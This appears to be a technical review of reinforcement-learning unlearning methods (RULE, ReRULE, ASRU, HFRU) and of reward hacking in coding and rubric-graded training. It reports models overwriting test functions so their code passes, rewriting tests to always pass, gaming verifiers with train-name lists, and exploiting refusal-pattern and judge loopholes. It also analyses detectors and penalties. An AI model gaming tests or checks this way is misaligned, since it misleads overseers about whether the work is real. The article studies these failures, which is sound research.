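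The naturalness score combines readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. More than four-fifths of its rise came from helpfulness, which went from 26.4 to 71.9. The rating instructions give "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" as an example of a perfectly helpful reply, and "I don't know" as an example of the least helpful. Helpfulness here is close to what the forget branch rewards, which is a refusal that names the target. The increase shows that the model learned the intended style of refusal, but not that users would find its replies more useful.

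The truthfulness ratings are also doubtful. In one published example, the question is where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11. The original model answered "Durham, New Hampshire" and received the maximum truthfulness rating, although the correct answer is Durham, Maine. RULE's reply, "I'm not familiar with Stephen King," received the maximum on all three scales.

RULE preserved performance outside the target's neighbourhood. RWKU's fluency score rose slightly, from 704.6 to 711.8, and reasoning and factuality barely changed. The pure refusal reward R4 had lowered fluency at every model size, so RULE's result is evidence that its refusals did not spread to unrelated instructions.

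### Is RULE Pareto optimal?

The paper's title says that RULE "achieves forget-retain Pareto optimality". A method is Pareto optimal within a group if no other method in the group does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This is a weak requirement. On forget and retain scores alone, the original model meets it, because nothing else retains as much. SimNPO and gradient ascent with retain training also meet it. RULE with GRPO narrowly fails, because the PPO version is better by 0.3 and 0.2 points on the two measures. The GRPO version becomes Pareto optimal if naturalness is added as a third measure.

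The claim also omits the size of the retain loss, which was 13.9 points with GRPO. Every baseline in the paper kept more neighbouring knowledge than any version of RULE that had completed both stages. A developer who required a retain score of at least 75 would have to reject all three of these versions and could choose SimNPO. For someone who could accept a slightly lower score, RULE with PPO is a good tradeoff, since switching to it from SimNPO lowers the forget score by 12.7 points and the retain score by 2.6. Switching from PPO to Reinforce++ lowers the forget score by only another 4.8 points and the retain score by another 9.7.

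The headline figures in the abstract come from different versions of RULE. The improvement of 17.5 in forgetting comes from the Reinforce++ version, which lost 23.4 retain points, and the improvement of 16.3 in naturalness comes from the GRPO version.

The GRPO version's retain score fell by 10.2 points in the warm-up and by another 3.7 despite the boundary branch. This may be because the boundary questions and the neighbour probes test different things. Questions about Rowling teach the model that it can answer questions about other novelists. The probes are about things connected with King, such as the cast of the film of *The Shining*, and a model could learn to answer every question about Rowling while still refusing these.

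### What the ablations removed

Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using GRPO.

| Version | Forget | Naturalness | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| No warm-up | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Instruction to refuse instead of warm-up | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Boundary set replaced | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

Without the warm-up, the forget score fell only from 76.9 to 71.4. The reward was unchanged, so the drop was probably small because the model rarely sampled the refusals it was supposed to learn. The next version used a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse questions about the target during generation, then omitted the prompt during training. The model forgot more, but its retain score fell to 65.5, worse than with full RULE. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treated refusals as arbitrary variation because it had no lasting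 instruction to connect them with.

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues trained on the forget questions and replaced the boundary set with questions from another target's forget set. They describe this change in two ways that suggest different rewards. In one description, they call the new questions "unrelated rejection targets", which suggests that the model had to refuse them too. That would mean the experiment rewarded refusal everywhere. In the other, they say that the model was supposed to retain the other target's information, which suggests that it was rewarded for answering the new questions. If so, the experiment kept a two-sided reward and changed only how closely the permitted questions matched the forbidden ones.

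Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a collapse into universal refusal, but the naturalness score doesn't fit this interpretation well. Their rating instructions favour polite refusals that name the target, so a model that gave one to every question should have scored highly. The raters used a scale from 1 to 5. If 100 corresponds to a rating of 5, the lowest possible score is 20, so the model's score of 25.4 is close to the bottom on readability, helpfulness and truthfulness together. The model may have produced broken text instead of refusals. The ablation is good evidence that the choice of contrasting questions matters, but it doesn't establish what a one-sided refusal reward does.

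A theorem in the paper offers little further support. It gives a lower upper bound on the error rate for RULE than for supervised refusal training, but this does not prove that RULE's error rate is lower. The bound for supervised training includes the worst possible error on retained questions because its training data contains none of them. Supervised training on the same boundary questions would avoid this term.

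### What the patterns and the threshold let through

The published refusal patterns and the formula leave several loopholes. The June 2025 paper's experiments did not test any of them, so the discussion below is analysis. Zhang and colleagues mention trials of other reward designs in the notes released with their code, but give no results.

The most direct loophole is to hedge and then disclose the answer anyway. "I'm not sure, but I think Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" contains a refusal pattern and the target's name, so it earns the full reward. The patterns also match some sentences that express no uncertainty. They include "must find", presumably to catch replies such as "I must find more information", so "In *It*, Stephen King's heroes must find the monster" counts as a refusal and earns 1. On a boundary question, "Harry must find the Horcruxes" also counts as a refusal and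 loses half its reward.

In other places the patterns are too narrow. They cover "can't help" but not "can't discuss", so the refusal at the top of the first table would earn 0.5, the same as stating the fact. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to learn the listed wordings.

Rewarding the target's name creates a separate problem when the name is the answer. If someone asks who wrote *The Shining*, "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" earns a reward of 1 but reveals the answer. RWKU's adversarial probes include such reverse questions. Of the three kinds of probe, RULE scored worst on the adversarial ones, at 38.3 with GRPO. The paper does not break this score down by type of attack, so it is unknown how much rewarding the name contributed.

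For boundary questions, word overlap is a poor test of accuracy. Suppose the reference is "J.K. Rowling was born in the town of Yate in 1965." Replacing "Yate" with "Bath" makes the answer false but keeps about 90% of the words, enough to pass most thresholds. The correct one-word answer "Yate" would probably fail. A false answer that falls below the threshold still earns 0.5 as long as it isn't a refusal, so this part of the reward preserves the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

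The model probably seldom found the worst of these loopholes during training. The warm-up made plain refusals common, so a group would usually contain one that scored at least as well as a hedged leak. Zhang and colleagues report that the patterns agreed with human labels on over 95% of answers sampled during training. But hedged leaks and plain refusals earn the same reward, so the reward does not push the model to stop producing leaks once they appear. Some of these leaks could be contributing to the remaining forget score of 27.7.

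### ReRULE: replaying hard cases

In June 2026, Pang and colleagues kept RULE's reward and changed how often training uses each group of answers. Their replay method, ReRULE, stores groups whose average reward falls below a threshold. After a set number of steps, each ordinary GRPO update comes with a second one, based on 32 stored groups. Total training time rose by only 5% to 11%, because generating new answers takes much of the time and the second update reuses old ones.

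On RWKU, the forget score improved from 27.7 to 24.2 and the retain score from 73.7 to 74.1, while naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1. The RULE figures are identical to those in the original paper, where training lasted 20 steps. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 37 steps, so some of the extra forgetting may come from longer training.

Their main result is on MUSE-Books, a benchmark for forgetting the Harry Potter books, using Llama 2 7B. Replay raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2 with no loss of forgetting. However, Zhang and colleagues had reported 55.6 for RULE without replay on the same benchmark and model, with the same share of the data. Replay may therefore have only made up for a weak run of RULE. A control experiment does support the choice of hard cases, because the retain score stayed at 46.3 when the buffer stored groups at random. On TOFU, where fewer questions were hard,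 replay left forgetting unchanged and slightly lowered utility.

Pang and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.4 as storing only cases with a reward of 0, but the threshold applies to a group's average reward, so it also admits groups with a few successes among many failures. The model can learn from replaying those groups. It learns nothing from replaying a group in which every answer scored 0, because all the advantages are zero. The same is true of a group of eight leaks that each earn 0.5 for naming King, however often training replays it.

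ReRULE therefore changes the efficiency of training but not its incentives. It gives hard questions more weight in the updates, but it ranks the possible answers to any one question exactly as RULE does and still gives full reward to a hedged leak.

### ASRU: a similar reward for images and text

*ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a two-branch reward to models that answer questions about pictures. Its main benchmark pairs invented people with face images and personal facts. The warm-up adjusted a single weight matrix to move the model's internal activations for the faces to be forgotten towards those for faces it had never seen. Even at the best layer, the 4-billion-parameter model then refused in only about 8% of samples. That may be enough, because at this rate about half of all groups of eight samples contain a refusal.

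Unlike ReRULE, ASRU changes the reward. It reuses RULE's refusal patterns but drops the reward for naming the target. A program applies the following checks in order.

| Check | Forget question | Boundary question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | 1 |
| Is a refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Has partial word overlap with the true answer | 0.5 if above 0 and below 0.4 | 0.5 if above 0.6 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

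The program checks for the true answer first, so a hedged leak can get 0 even though it contains a refusal. This works only if the program looks for the true answer inside a longer reply. Guang and colleagues specify only exact or normalised matching, and if the whole reply has to match, a hedged leak still earns 1. They intended the half reward for low overlap to separate meaningful replies from garbled text, but it creates a new weakness, because a reworded leak or an invented fact that shares a few words with the truth also earns it.

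Guang and colleagues also ran the one-sided test that RULE's ablation did not provide, by training an 8-billion-parameter model on the forget set alone.

| Training | Forget overlap | Retain overlap | Quality of refusals (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.600 | 0.570 | – |
| Full ASRU | 0.398 | 0.540 | 3.01 |
| No boundary set | 0.225 | 0.227 | 4.18 |
| Boundary set of unrelated questions | 0.29 | 0.30 | – |

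Without a boundary set, the model forgot more and refused better, but its retain score fell almost as far as its forget score. The rise in refusal quality is consistent with refusals spreading to questions the model should have answered. Using unrelated questions as the boundary set was hardly better than having none, which supports RULE's use of permitted questions that closely resemble the forbidden ones. The full method kept nearly all of the retained knowledge, but its answers to forget questions still had two-thirds of their original overlap with the correct answers.

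## HFRU: rewarding a broader category in vision-language models

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a language decoder, which reads those vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer. Guang and colleagues taught such models to refuse questions about certain faces. In May 2026, Jia and colleagues published HFRU (Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning), which instead rewards the model for naming a broader category. For example, a model that has to forget dogs should call the dog in a photo "an animal".

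HFRU is meant to prevent a degenerate policy, usually called hallucination, in which the model stops saying "dog" and says "rabbit" instead. Some older unlearning methods cause this directly. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested one that trains the model on randomly chosen wrong answers. Shown a photo of the singer Rihanna, the model identified her as Donald Trump. An automated judge gave this method a hallucination score of 5.0, compared with 1.8 and 2.9 for the two original models.

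### Word replacement, then GRPO

Jia and colleagues used two image collections. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. The model had to forget dogs and elephants and keep giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. The second collection, VGGFace2, contains faces, and they used ten public figures from it. The model had to forget the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne, and keep the other seven.

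Stage 1 is supervised training on false captions. The original model writes a caption for each dog photo, a program replaces "dog" with the name of another animal, and a language model corrects the grammar. For faces, the program replaces the correct name with the name of someone the model should still recognise. This training is meant to break the link between the picture and the correct name, but it also teaches the model to make things up, which stage 2 has to undo.

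Stage 2 is GRPO with five answers per prompt. It adjusts only the vision encoder and leaves the decoder frozen. The reward for an answer $y$ about an image in the forget set is

$$R_{\text{forget}}(y)=-\lambda_1\,n(y)+\lambda_2\,h(y)$$

Here $n(y)$ counts the target words and their synonyms in the answer, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains a word for the broader category and 0 otherwise. For PACS, $\lambda_1$ is 0.3, $\lambda_2$ is 0.5, and the category words are "animal" and synonyms such as "pet", "creature" and "mammal". Images in the retain set have a separate reward, which is 1 if the answer contains any keyword from the retain list and 0 otherwise. As written, this formula does not require the keyword to match the picture. For a photo of a giraffe, the answer "a figure in a room" would get a reward of 1, because the list includes "figure" as a synonym for a person and "room" as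 a synonym for a house.

The table applies the forget reward to an invented group of five answers about a dog on a lawn.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog lies on the grass." | −0.3 | −0.68 |
| "A dog, perhaps a terrier, lies on the grass." | −0.6 | −1.46 |
| "A rabbit lies on the grass." | 0 | +0.10 |
| "An animal, probably a dog, lies on the grass." | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| "The animal on the grass is a rabbit." | +0.5 | +1.41 |

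An invented description gets the highest reward in this group, 0.5. The answer HFRU is designed to produce, "An animal lies on the grass", would also get 0.5, so the reward does not rank the true description above the false one. The fourth answer names the dog but still has a positive advantage, because the bonus for "animal" is larger than the penalty for one target word.

Other answers can also earn the full bonus without a suitable description. "There are no animals in this picture" contains a category word but is false. "A four-legged pet that barks" is true but reveals that the animal is a dog, much like the reworded leaks in text models. A model could also write "An animal" for every picture of a dog or an elephant and describe nothing else.

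### Lemma 1 and its missing condition

Jia and colleagues support the bonus with Lemma 1. They compare two ideal policies that have the same reference policy and KL penalty. One maximises the reward's penalty term alone ($\lambda_2=0$), and the other maximises the penalty term plus the bonus. Assuming that the reference policy gives category words a nonzero probability, they conclude that the policy trained with the bonus has a strictly lower probability, averaged over the forget set, of mentioning at least one object that is not in the picture.

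The proof starts from the KL-regularised optimum, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Adding the bonus increases the weight of every answer with a category word, so the normalising constant grows. The proof then relies on the claim that hallucinated answers contain no valid category word "by construction". If that is true, their weights stay the same while the constant grows, so their probabilities fall.

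The definitions don't support that step. The lemma defines a hallucinated answer as one that mentions at least one absent object, and such an answer can also contain the word "animal", as in the last row of the table.

The calculation can be repeated without this step. For one picture and prompt, let $H$ be the share of hallucinated answers under the ideal penalty-only policy. Let $a$ be the fraction of those answers that earn the bonus, $b$ the fraction of all other answers that earn it, and $m=e^{\lambda_2/\beta}$ the factor by which the bonus multiplies an answer's weight. With the bonus, the new share $H'$ satisfies

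$$\frac{H'}{1-H'}=\frac{H}{1-H}\cdot\frac{1+a(m-1)}{1+b(m-1)}$$

Since $m>1$, hallucination falls only if $a<b$, that is, if hallucinated answers earn the bonus less often than the others. It stays the same if $a=b$ and rises if $a>b$. The lemma's proof covers only $a=0$.

A small example satisfies every stated assumption but contradicts the conclusion. Suppose the penalty-only policy writes "The animal on the grass is a rabbit" 10% of the time, "An animal lies on the grass" 5% of the time, and "Something furry lies on the grass" the remaining 85%. Jia and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so the bonus of 0.5 multiplies the weight of the first two answers by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. The third answer then almost never appears, and the rabbit hallucination rises from 10% to 67% of answers.

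With such a large multiplier, nearly all of the ideal policy's answers contain a category word. Its hallucination rate is therefore the rate among the answers that already earned the bonus, however rare they were. Adding the assumption that $a<b$ would make the lemma correct, but whether $a<b$ depends on the model and the category word, so it has to be measured.

### Results on objects and faces

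The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in percent. "Forget" is the share of answers about forget images that contain no target word, and "retain" is the share of answers about retain images that contain the right word. The last three rows come from an ablation that removed one reward term at a time.

| Training | PACS: forget | PACS: retain | PACS: hallucination | Faces: forget | Faces: retain | Faces: hallucination |
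|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 | 95.7 | 0 | 22.3 | 80.6 | 3.7 |
| Stage 1 only | 71.0 | 95.6 | 29.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| GRPO only | 97.8 | 98.3 | 0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Full HFRU | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.25 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 1.34 |
| HFRU without penalty | 78.8 | 99.1 | 1.75 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 2.0 |
| HFRU without bonus | 97.8 | 99.3 | 27.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| HFRU without retain reward | 99.0 | 95.8 | 0.25 | 99.3 | 80.6 | 0.67 |

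Models trained with full HFRU forgot the target knowledge almost completely, kept the permitted knowledge and rarely hallucinated. They did so in about one caption in 400 on PACS and four answers in 300 on faces. Their average score on four general benchmarks barely changed. Forgetting also carried over to the sketches in PACS, which were excluded from training. On these, the model avoided the target words in 99.5% of captions and named the retained categories in 95.1%. Jia and colleagues did not repeat the runs to estimate random variation, citing the cost of reinforcement learning, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

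The hallucination rate can miss captions that have nothing to do with the image. Jia and colleagues describe it as the share of outputs completely irrelevant to the image, but the judge, Qwen3-8B, is given only the text and the name of the target. For PACS, it counts a caption as hallucinated only if the caption confidently identifies the main subject as exactly one wrong animal. It would not count nonsense, or a caption that describes a dog photo as an empty house. On PACS, gradient ascent avoided the target words in every caption and had a hallucination rate of zero, but it named the right category in only 8% of captions for retained images. Kim and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own test, where a gradient-ascent model got the best possible hallucination score even though its sample answer repeated the word "known".

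On PACS, none of the eight older methods that Jia and colleagues tested had a hallucination rate above 0.75%. The high rate there came from HFRU's own first stage. On faces, however, one older method, SimNPO, gave a wrong name in every answer, and another did so in about a fifth.

### What each reward term contributed

The ablation gives strong evidence that the bonus removes hallucinations after stage 1. Without the bonus, GRPO barely changed the hallucination rate on PACS, from 29% to 27%, and raised it on faces from 86.7% to 99.7%. The faces rate then equalled the forgetting rate, so practically every answer that avoided the right name gave a wrong one. With the bonus, the rates were 0.25% on PACS and 1.34% on faces. Removing the retain reward left hallucination just as low, so that reward does not explain the drop.

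The experiment does not show what the penalty alone would do to a model that skipped stage 1. The only row for GRPO without stage 1 uses the full reward, including the bonus, so the motivating claim that a model forbidden to say "dog" will say "rabbit" instead is untested. Even after stage 1 had taught the model to invent answers, most PACS captions from the version trained without the bonus contained neither a target word nor a single, confidently named wrong animal.

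Without the penalty, 21% of PACS captions still named the target, probably because a caption with both "dog" and "animal" then earned the full bonus. On faces, the bonus alone stopped the model from naming the target when asked who was in the picture, but removing the penalty roughly halved forgetting on yes-or-no questions about the same people.

The retain reward explains why the full method scores higher than the original model on retained faces. The model named 99.7% of them correctly when trained with this reward, and 80.6%, the same as the original model, when trained without it. The improvement came from learning new information about seven people, not just preserving what the model already knew.

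Stage 1 added surprisingly little to these scores. A model trained with GRPO alone produced no hallucinations on either collection and forgot nearly as well on PACS. Stage 1 helped mainly on a separate recognition test with faces.

### An apology as a category

For faces, HFRU's "broader category" is the word "sorry", which signals a refusal. A real category for Alex Ferguson would be "man" or "football manager". In this setting, HFRU therefore rewards refusals and detects them by a single word, which makes it easier to exploit than RULE's list of refusal patterns.

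After training with GRPO alone, a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, avoided the names of the three forgotten people in 99.7% of answers and correctly named the retained people in 98.9%, but it hallucinated in 58.3% of its answers about the forgotten people. In the published sample, the model identifies the person as the French politician Jean-Marc Ayrault, says that this is incorrect, looks again several times, and finally writes "I'm sorry—I made a mistake." The answer contains "sorry" and no forbidden name, so it earns the full bonus. Jia and colleagues call this reward hacking. The answer is also a counterexample to the proof's claim that hallucinated answers never earn the bonus.

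The HFRU paper attributes the hallucinations to GRPO, but the original Qwen3 model already hallucinated in 66% of its answers, so the bonus mostly failed to remove hallucinations that were already there. The same reward eliminated hallucination in Qwen2.5, probably because GRPO had more honest refusals to reinforce. Before training, Qwen2.5 gave neither the right name nor a confident wrong one in about 19% of its answers about the three people, compared with under 2% for Qwen3.

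To solve this, Jia and colleagues changed stage 1 instead of the reward. They replaced some of the false names in the training data with "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to identify the person in the image", and trained the decoder as well as the encoder. The model still hallucinated in 66.7% of answers after this stage, but in only 1% after GRPO. A plain apology still earns the same reward as a wrong name followed by an apology, but the new stage 1 made the plain apology common enough for GRPO to converge on it.

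### Checking whether the broader answer is true

A reward could instead give the bonus only when the broader answer is correct. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, tested this while working on the opposite problem, where models say "flower" when they could say "daisy". A language model compared each answer with the true label and classified it as wrong, an abstention, correct but generic, or specific. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on bird photos and tested it on flowers, food and pets.

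| Answers that earn a reward | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| Specific only | 21.5% |
| Also closely related broader categories | 16.4% |
| Also much broader categories | 12.6% |
| Also abstentions | 16.5% |

The untrained model was wrong 15.4% of the time. Credit for correct generic answers therefore reduced errors, which supports the idea behind HFRU's bonus. Adding credit for abstentions made the result worse, so a larger choice of safe answers does not always help. The important difference from HFRU is that "flower" earns nothing if the picture shows a dog. HFRU's training images are labelled, so it could approximate this check by withholding the bonus whenever an answer also names an animal that is not in the picture.

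For faces, a truthful answer can also be more informative than a refusal. Kim and colleagues trained models to describe what is visible, such as hair and clothing, using descriptions that the original model wrote when told to ignore the person's identity. On their informativeness scale, these models scored 3.4 and 4.0, while models trained to refuse scored 1.0. Neither kind of model revealed personal details in the tests.

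### The yes-or-no recognition test

A model can stop writing "dog" while still recognising dogs. To test for this, Jia and colleagues asked "Is there any dog in the image?" and "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" They counted any reply other than "yes" as forgetting for forget images, and "yes" as retention for retain images.

They found that forgetting on this test dropped sharply when they trained the decoder along with the encoder, although they show the result only in a chart. They attribute the drop to a shortcut in which the decoder learns to avoid writing "dog" whatever the encoder's output, because the reward checks only for certain words in captions and names. "Yes" is not one of those words, so the shortcut doesn't affect yes-or-no answers. If the decoder is frozen, training can make "dog" less likely only by changing the vectors that represent the picture, which also affects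 the answer to the yes-or-no question. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes encoder-only training as more effective on such questions.

But freezing the decoder was not enough by itself. With GRPO alone on the encoder, Qwen2.5 still answered "yes" for half of the photos of forgotten people, though it almost never named them. Adding stage 1 raised forgetting on this test from 50.3% to 96.3%. Removing the penalty from the full method lowered it to 51.0%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 81.3%. Training the decoder is not always harmful, since the Qwen3 model whose decoder was trained in stage 1 reached 99.7%.

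The test is also hard to interpret because "yes" is the correct answer to every question Jia and colleagues report, and vision-language models tend to say "yes" regardless of the picture. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found that one widely used model said "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where only about half of the correct answers were "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The original model in the HFRU experiments named the three people in 78% of their photos but answered "yes" in 99%, and this bias may explain part of the gap. A model that fails the test may recognise Ferguson, or it may say "yes" to any name. A model that passes may have learned to say "no" to every question about certain pictures. Asking whether a photo of Ferguson shows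 someone else, and whether a photo of someone else shows Ferguson, would help to distinguish these cases.

Jia and colleagues also tried to show directly what the model's internal vectors represent. They trained a network to translate the original model's vectors into input for an image generator, then used it to generate pictures from the unlearned models' vectors. The pictures still showed recognisable features of the forgotten subject for most older methods, but not for HFRU. However, the network was trained on the original model, so HFRU may have erased the features or may have moved them into a form that the network cannot translate.

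Encoder-only training also cannot change the answers to typed questions without a picture, because these questions never pass through the vision encoder and the decoder is frozen. The model may fail to recognise Ferguson's face and still recount his career. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found signs that knowledge of a person is spread across the vision and language parts of a model. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that even with methods that can change the decoder, forgetting learned from questions with pictures carried over only partly to questions in text. HFRU therefore blocks identification from a photo, but anyone who types the person's name can still get the facts that person wanted the model to stop disclosing.

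## Coding and rubric-graded tasks: adding a term against a known exploit

Studies of unlearning have shown models exploiting their rewards, but few follow an exploit from its first appearance or compare remedies for it. Researchers working on code, logic and mathematics have done both, often because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Their results help predict whether a new reward term will remove an exploit or lead the model to a different one.

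### Overwriting the tests

In December 2025, researchers released a coding environment with a deliberate flaw. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to solve medium and hard problems from the practice website LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more if a function called "run_tests" finished without an error. The model could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. The prompt included the function's name, but not the fact that the model could overwrite it.

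Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, which was enough for GRPO to reinforce it. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of answers they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Some of their replacement functions printed results without checking them, and others returned immediately.

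*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of such behaviour. In one, reinforcement learning mostly inherits hacking from the original model, and in the other it amplifies hacking. Each account is partly right here, because the behaviour was present but very rare in the original model and training made it dominant. In unlearning, exploits can be much more common from the start, as refusals were in the smaller warm-started Qwen2.5 models.

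The amount of reward a model can earn by solving problems properly also affects whether it hacks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models write access to their tests. The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own solutions failed the new tests too. After about 10 steps they mostly tried to solve the problems properly, and after about 25 they returned to rewriting, this time writing tests that always passed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly, while Llama 3.2 3B still returned to hacking. Hacking took over sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. This finding probably carries over to unlearning, where the genuine reward comes from useful general answers. It is a further reason to use a warm start.

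### Penalising flagged answers or excluding them

Experiments in the December environment tested two ways of using a detector. The first subtracted 3 from the reward of every flagged answer, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. The second excluded flagged answers from the update, so they were neither reinforced nor discouraged. Each combination of method and detector had three runs.

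Both methods worked with a perfect detector, which ran the real tests. Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty and reached 0.9% with exclusion. The small rise under exclusion probably came from answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. The detector did not flag these answers, so training kept reinforcing the overwriting. The penalty discouraged overwriting whenever it led to a hack, but exclusion did nothing to counter this reinforcement. Both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why.

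They then made the detector less reliable by flipping 10% or 30% of its labels. They also tried a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language model judge. In most runs, hacking either stopped entirely or ended up in 40% to 60% of answers. Hacking exceeded 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with the penalty.

A detector's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether hacking would take over. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training, but hacking took over none of the runs that used it for a penalty. Hacking did take over one of the three penalty runs with a 90% accurate detector. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and using it for a penalty still gave some protection. With three runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

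Detector accuracy had a clearer effect on coding ability, which fell as detectors became less accurate. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with exclusion solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with the penalty. When a detector wrongly flags a good answer, exclusion only discards it, whereas the penalty teaches the model to avoid similar answers.

The failed penalty run shows how large a penalty has to be. Let $c$ be the reward for passing the tests, $P$ the penalty and $m$ the share of hacks that the detector misses. Ignoring false alarms, a hack earns on average

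$$c-(1-m)P$$

more than a genuine attempt that fails. With $c=P=3$ and $m=0.1$, the difference is 0.3, so hacking pays even though the detector catches nine hacks in ten. The penalty must exceed $c/(1-m)$, or 3.33 in this case. The researchers suggested 4, but a larger penalty also makes false alarms more costly.

GRPO can make one missed hack very influential. Suppose none of the 16 answers in a group solves the problem, one hack escapes the detector, and the other 15 earn only the 0.5 for formatting. The missed hack then gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26.

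The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for reworded leaks, with refusals or other common answers in place of failed programs. The perfect detector's success does not carry over, because no program can decide with certainty whether a paraphrase reveals the target. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, used a system prompt instead of a detector. During training, the prompt encouraged the model to exploit the tests or told it about the loophole, and the researchers removed the prompt for evaluation. They wanted the model to associate hacking with the instruction instead of doing it everywhere. Protection was modest and varied widely between runs. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

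### Shortcuts that a verifier accepts

A verifier can accept a bad answer even if the model cannot tamper with the verifier. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones were travelling east. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." But the usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right label for each listed train. A model can therefore pass by listing each eastbound train by number, as in "train 0 is eastbound."

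Helff and colleagues detected this shortcut by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and checking the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works after renaming, but a list of train names fails. Of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts on 368, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting on just over 80, and GPT-5 on 4. Models that the researchers classified as not trained with verifiable rewards used none. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models known to have had this training also used none.

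Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model in the same way except for the verifier. With the usual verifier, the reward began to exceed the score on the renamed tasks at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed tasks, the gap stayed close to zero.

Renaming removes the incentive to list names, but it does not rule out every shortcut. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and lengths. That answer would contain no general rule, but it would still hold after renaming. It would therefore pass both checks, and the measured gap would not reveal it.

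A similar check might work for unlearning. If the question named J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King, a general answer about writing novels would still fit, but "a former schoolteacher from Maine" would not. The check could catch reworded leaks without a word list, although it would need a judge to decide whether the answer fits. It would not catch refusals or nonsense, which fit both authors equally well.

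Whether a model exploits a verifier's mistake depends on how easily the model can find it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the feature was the word "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly". The model did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a language-model judge. Gupta and Joshi report that the model being trained began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short unlearning run could therefore end before a model finds a loophole that a longer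 run would expose.

Repairing a verifier against known exploits can help without making it secure. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Its average number of wrong acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that these errors had caused. But a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

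Such problems may not show in the reward curve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record may not be enough to determine whether answers are correct, and proposes a correction that uses independent labels for some of them. In unlearning, a rising disclosure reward is likewise not enough to determine whether the model's answers are correct.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

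For open-ended questions, a language model can grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. All the weights in their data are positive, so the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise.

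This reward can rise without the answer improving, either because the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. To measure wrongly credited criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at those that the training judge had newly credited in each 25-step interval. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

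| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
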